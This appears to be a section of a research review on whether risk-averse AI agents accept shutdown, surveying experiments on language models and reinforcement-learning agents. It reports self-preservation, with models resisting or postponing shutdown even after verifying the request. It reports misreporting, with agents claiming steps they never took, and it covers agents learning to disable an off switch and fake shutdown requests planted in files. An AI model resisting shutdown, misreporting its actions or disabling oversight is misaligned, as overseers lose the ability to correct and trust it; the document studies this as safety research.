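Yes-or-no questionnaires are even less informative. Three of the four untrained models scored within three percentage points of 50% on separate tests of risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking attitudes. A model that gave the same answer to every question would score 50%.

Training can also make a model more risk-averse than intended. The best Gemma-4-31B student turned down every gamble in a set that a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would have accepted, and it put nothing into the gamble when dividing a budget. Training raised its rate of choosing the CARA option from 23% to 81% when the stakes were GPU-hours, a measure of computing time, but left the rate at 15% when the stakes were lives. If such a model judged shutdown by the effect on other people, its training might make little difference to whether it accepted shutdown.

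### Risk aversion and answers about survival

Dhoot and colleagues also gave their models a multiple-choice questionnaire on "survival instinct". They trained two control models of each type, one to be risk-neutral and one to be risk-seeking. The figures are the share of answers that matched the questionnaire's key for survival instinct:

| Model | Untrained | Risk-averse, mean of 12 | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
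|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 64% | 69% | 50% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 68% | 78% | 80% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69% | 74% | 79% | 57% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79% | 73% | 76% | 27% |

The risk-neutral models have the highest score of the three kinds in every row, so the score does not steadily rise or fall as risk aversion increases. The differences between the risk-averse and risk-neutral models are small, and each control comes from a single training run, so this is weak evidence for any effect.

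It is also unclear what the scores measure. Training Gemma-4-31B to seek risk lowered its "wealth-seeking" score from 81% to 27%, when one would expect it to rise. Risk-averse training also increased the preference for immediate over later reward in all four models, in Qwen3.8-27B from 33% to 72% on average. An agent that cares less about later rewards has less to lose by being switched off, so even a clear change in the survival scores might have come from impatience rather than risk aversion.

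### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter and co-authors at Palisade Research published the best-known tests of shutdown behaviour in 2025 and again in 2026. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes how thirteen models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their own shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

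Instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt added that this applied even if the task was unfinished, but fell to 2% when the prompt put shutdown ahead of every other instruction. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that most models resisted more when the researchers moved the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers usually put their standing instructions.

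Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a less alarming explanation than self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, the team examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same environment and concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. Resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, resistance also disappeared in three leading models when the team told them they would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system. A model trying to survive should have resisted more on hearing this.

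The result doesn't prove that unclear instructions were the only cause. A model would behave the same way if it had a weak preference for continuing that a clear order outweighed. Schlatter and co-authors also found that telling models they would never run again modestly increased resistance among those that already resisted. This suggests that the models gave some weight to what shutdown would mean for them, or at least for their task.

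Whichever explanation is right, these tests can't reveal much about risk aversion. A wrong answer to a maths problem is no worse than no answer, so caution would make no difference to a model that cared only about solving the problems, just as it would make no difference to Russell's coffee robot. To test the effect of caution, researchers would have to give the model a task that could go badly wrong by the model's own standards.

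### Tests on newer models

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, replayed recordings of agents doing ordinary work, inserted a shutdown request, and observed what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check the request's digital signature, which shows whether the request came from the authorised operator. They ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models, using two sets of benchmark tasks and a collection of real conversations with software developers.

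The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on the real conversations. In a separate set of tests, the researchers sent the same requests without a signature. They also planted fake requests in files the agent had to read, where the right response was to carry on. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

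| Model | Failed to comply, signature available | Failed to comply, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

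Much of the apparent resistance therefore came from doubt about who was asking. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests but complied with all requests when it could verify who sent them. Without signatures, the models that most reliably obeyed genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with fake ones. An overseer who wants a useful agent to stop when told has to make her requests hard to forge.

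Doubt about the request explained only some of the failures. On the developer conversations, 61% of failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons given. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of failures included suspicion of the request and 22% included a statement that the task came first. On SWE-bench, about half of failures came with no explanation, and 14% included a statement that the work was nearly finished. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted a completed fix.

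Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. In 18.5% of the failures in the developer conversations, the model agreed to stop but selected "postpone". The models were answering from recorded histories, often of another agent's work, so they may have put less weight on finishing the task than an agent that had started it.

If agents resist shutdown because they want to finish their task, they might resist more near the end. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% early in the session to 1.2% late. Risk aversion could contribute to this rise, because a cautious agent values its plan more once little can go wrong. But on Terminal-Bench, the rate peaked at 4.5% near the middle and fell to 1.9% by the end, largely because Qwen became less suspicious.

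*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much more resistance when a simulated person left the decision to the agent. Its 142 scenarios involve shutdown, replacement, retraining, reports of the agent's own faults and other decisions that affect the agent. Across fifteen models, agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse such an outcome in 26.4% of episodes. In 70% of those episodes, or about 18% of the total, the person didn't get what they needed.

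Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 64% of episodes, although it failed to comply with at most 1.1% of signed requests in the tests of Biyani and colleagues. Direct orders and delegated decisions are very different situations, so a low rate in one is little evidence of a low rate in the other. A model's statements are also a poor guide to its actions. In 43% of self-preservation cases, the conversation looked cooperative, but the tool-use record showed that the agent had never taken the step it promised or claimed.

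Zhang and colleagues also varied eight features of the scenarios one at a time. Restricting the agent instead of deleting it cut the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome from 24% to 12%. This was the only change that made agents cite their own fate as the reason less often. Four other changes made them cite the task less often. So the agents' stated reasons, at least, give some support to both explanations.

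The effect of restriction fits the prediction that an agent resists less when the shutdown payoff is higher. But a risk-neutral agent would also resist less. The comparison doesn't change how uncertain the outcome of continuing is, so it can't distinguish a risk-averse agent from a risk-neutral one.

### Steering a model's answer about shutdown

Researchers can also try to change a model's response to shutdown directly. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, did this in a very small model that chose between STOP, which accepts a described shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running. The method has three steps:

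1. A classifier estimates from the model's internal activations whether the question concerns shutdown. If the estimate is below 0.45, nothing changes.
2. If the model prefers KEEP, the program shifts the activations h at one layer to h + a‖h‖v. The direction v comes from the gradient of the gap between the model's scores for KEEP and STOP, averaged over 24 training scenarios. Negative values of a should push the model towards STOP.
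3. The program tries five strengths, from 0.01 to 0.20, and keeps the weakest that changes the answer to STOP without making the model less likely to give a valid answer.

Davaripour tested 96 new shutdown scenarios, presenting each with its two answers in both orders. The method changed 2 of the 192 responses from KEEP to STOP. Two more responses changed in a smaller validation set, and no answers changed on questions unrelated to shutdown. Each of the four changes occurred in only one order, so the outcome depended on which letter stood for which answer. Davaripour describes the effect as small and highly selective, and points out that no real process was at stake.

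Even a stronger version would not show why the model preferred KEEP, because it acts on the model's answer, not on the value the model gives to shutdown or its attitude to risk.

### What agents learn from interruptions

Before language models, researchers asked whether an agent that people often interrupt during training would learn to avoid interruption. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that this depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 100 for completing its task, but one time in five the overseer takes control in a corridor on the way and makes it stop, so it gets 0. The robot can disable the overseer's switch beforehand by giving up 5 units of reward.

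An algorithm called Sarsa learns from the actions the robot takes, including the forced stops. It learns that the corridor is worth 80 and disabling the switch is worth 95, so it disables the switch. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, values each position by the best action available there. It learns that the corridor is worth 100, as if nobody would interfere, and leaves the switch alone. This works only if the interruption is a forced action. If the overseer's press ended the run instead, Q-learning would also value the corridor at 80.

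The same difference matters for a risk-averse learner. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 that took the forced stops into account would value the corridor at about 70.5 and would give up as much as 29.5 to disable the switch, compared with 20 for a risk-neutral agent. If it ignored the stops, as Q-learning does, it would give up nothing. In 2021 Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt extended the analysis to overseers who change an agent's actions in other ways. They found that some common algorithms ignore such changes, while others learn to avoid those that reduce reward.

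These results concern what an agent learns from being interrupted. A language model can also read that a shutdown is coming and infer how it would affect the task, even if it has never been shut down, so later researchers have had to test its behaviour directly.

Thornley and co-authors instead trained simple reinforcement-learning agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. They gave an agent less reward when it repeatedly chose runs of one length, and didn't let it observe or remember its earlier choices. Suppose an agent plays twice and earns 1 each time it completes its task, but only 0.5 the second time if it chooses the same length again. Its total is 2 if the lengths differ and 1.5 if they match. If it picks the long run with probability p each time, the lengths differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, so the agent does best by choosing between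 the two lengths at random with equal probability.

The method worked well in these simple agents. In the example, it would work for any agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its attitude to risk, because randomising raises the chance of the better total without making either total worse. An agent that judged its options by the worst 10% of outcomes would have no reason to randomise, since it would count only the 1.5 either way. The training also rewards agents for choosing randomly between lengths, but not for leaving a switch alone. Thornley argues on theoretical grounds that the first behaviour leads to the second, and a test would have to confirm this in each new kind of agent.

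### An experiment that would separate the predictions

No experiment described here both varies an agent's risk aversion and measures whether it accepts a working shutdown mechanism. Dhoot and colleagues come closest, but they measured questionnaire answers. A better test would vary the risk rule, the shutdown payoff s and the press probability q in one environment.

The agent could carry out the plan in the running example. An overseer presses the switch with probability q, whatever the agent does. Before starting, the agent may disable the switch for a price that comes off every outcome. In other runs the switch will fail unless the agent pays to maintain it. By varying these prices, researchers could find the most each agent would give up to disable the switch, or to keep it working, which the table shows as a negative number:

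| Rule | s = 0, q = 20% | s = 0, q = 80% | s = −150, q = 20% | s = −150, q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 14 | 56 | 44 | 176 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | −1.3 | −5.4 | 49 | 127 |
| Mean–variance, λ = 0.01 | 5.6 | −1.0 | 105 | 189 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −40 | −160 | −10 | −40 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 22 | 48 | 71 | 187 |

Most of the rules can be distinguished by whether the agent pays to keep the switch or to disable it. The CARA agent pays to keep it at s = 0 and to disable it at s = −150, whatever the press probability. The mean–variance agent's choice at s = 0 depends on the press probability. The CVaR agent always pays to keep the switch, and the risk-neutral and risk-weighted agents always pay to disable it. At s = 0, the risk-weighted agent offers more than the risk-neutral one when presses are rare and less when they are common.

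Researchers should start with small reinforcement-learning agents, because they can build the risk rule into the objective and confirm on separate gambles that the agent has learned it. For language models, they could use constitutions like those of Dhoot and colleagues. They could also adapt the method in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which trains a single model whose risk level developers can adjust during use. This would avoid comparing separately trained models that differ in other ways. Activation steering for risk aversion also allows comparisons within one model.

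The earlier experiments suggest several precautions. The agent should be able to verify who pressed the switch, and researchers should score its actions rather than its explanations. They should measure its patience separately, since training for risk aversion may also make it impatient. Some runs should let the agent switch itself off, because with that option a mean–variance agent would do so at s = 0 instead of disabling the overseer's switch. Others should replace the random overseer with one who presses the switch mostly when the plan is about to fail, to test whether a cautious agent values her judgement.

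Measuring prices would also make the experiment more sensitive than counting refusals. If 1% of agents resisted and risk aversion halved that rate, researchers counting refusals would need about 4,700 independent tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall from 24% to 12% would take only about 160 of each.

A language model might also leave the switch alone at every price because it was told to. The researchers would then have to repeat the experiment without any instruction about shutdown. If the prices it would pay matched its trained risk rule only in that version, risk aversion would be a fallback for when obedience fails. If they didn't match in either version, its choices between written gambles would poorly predict how it responds to an overseer.
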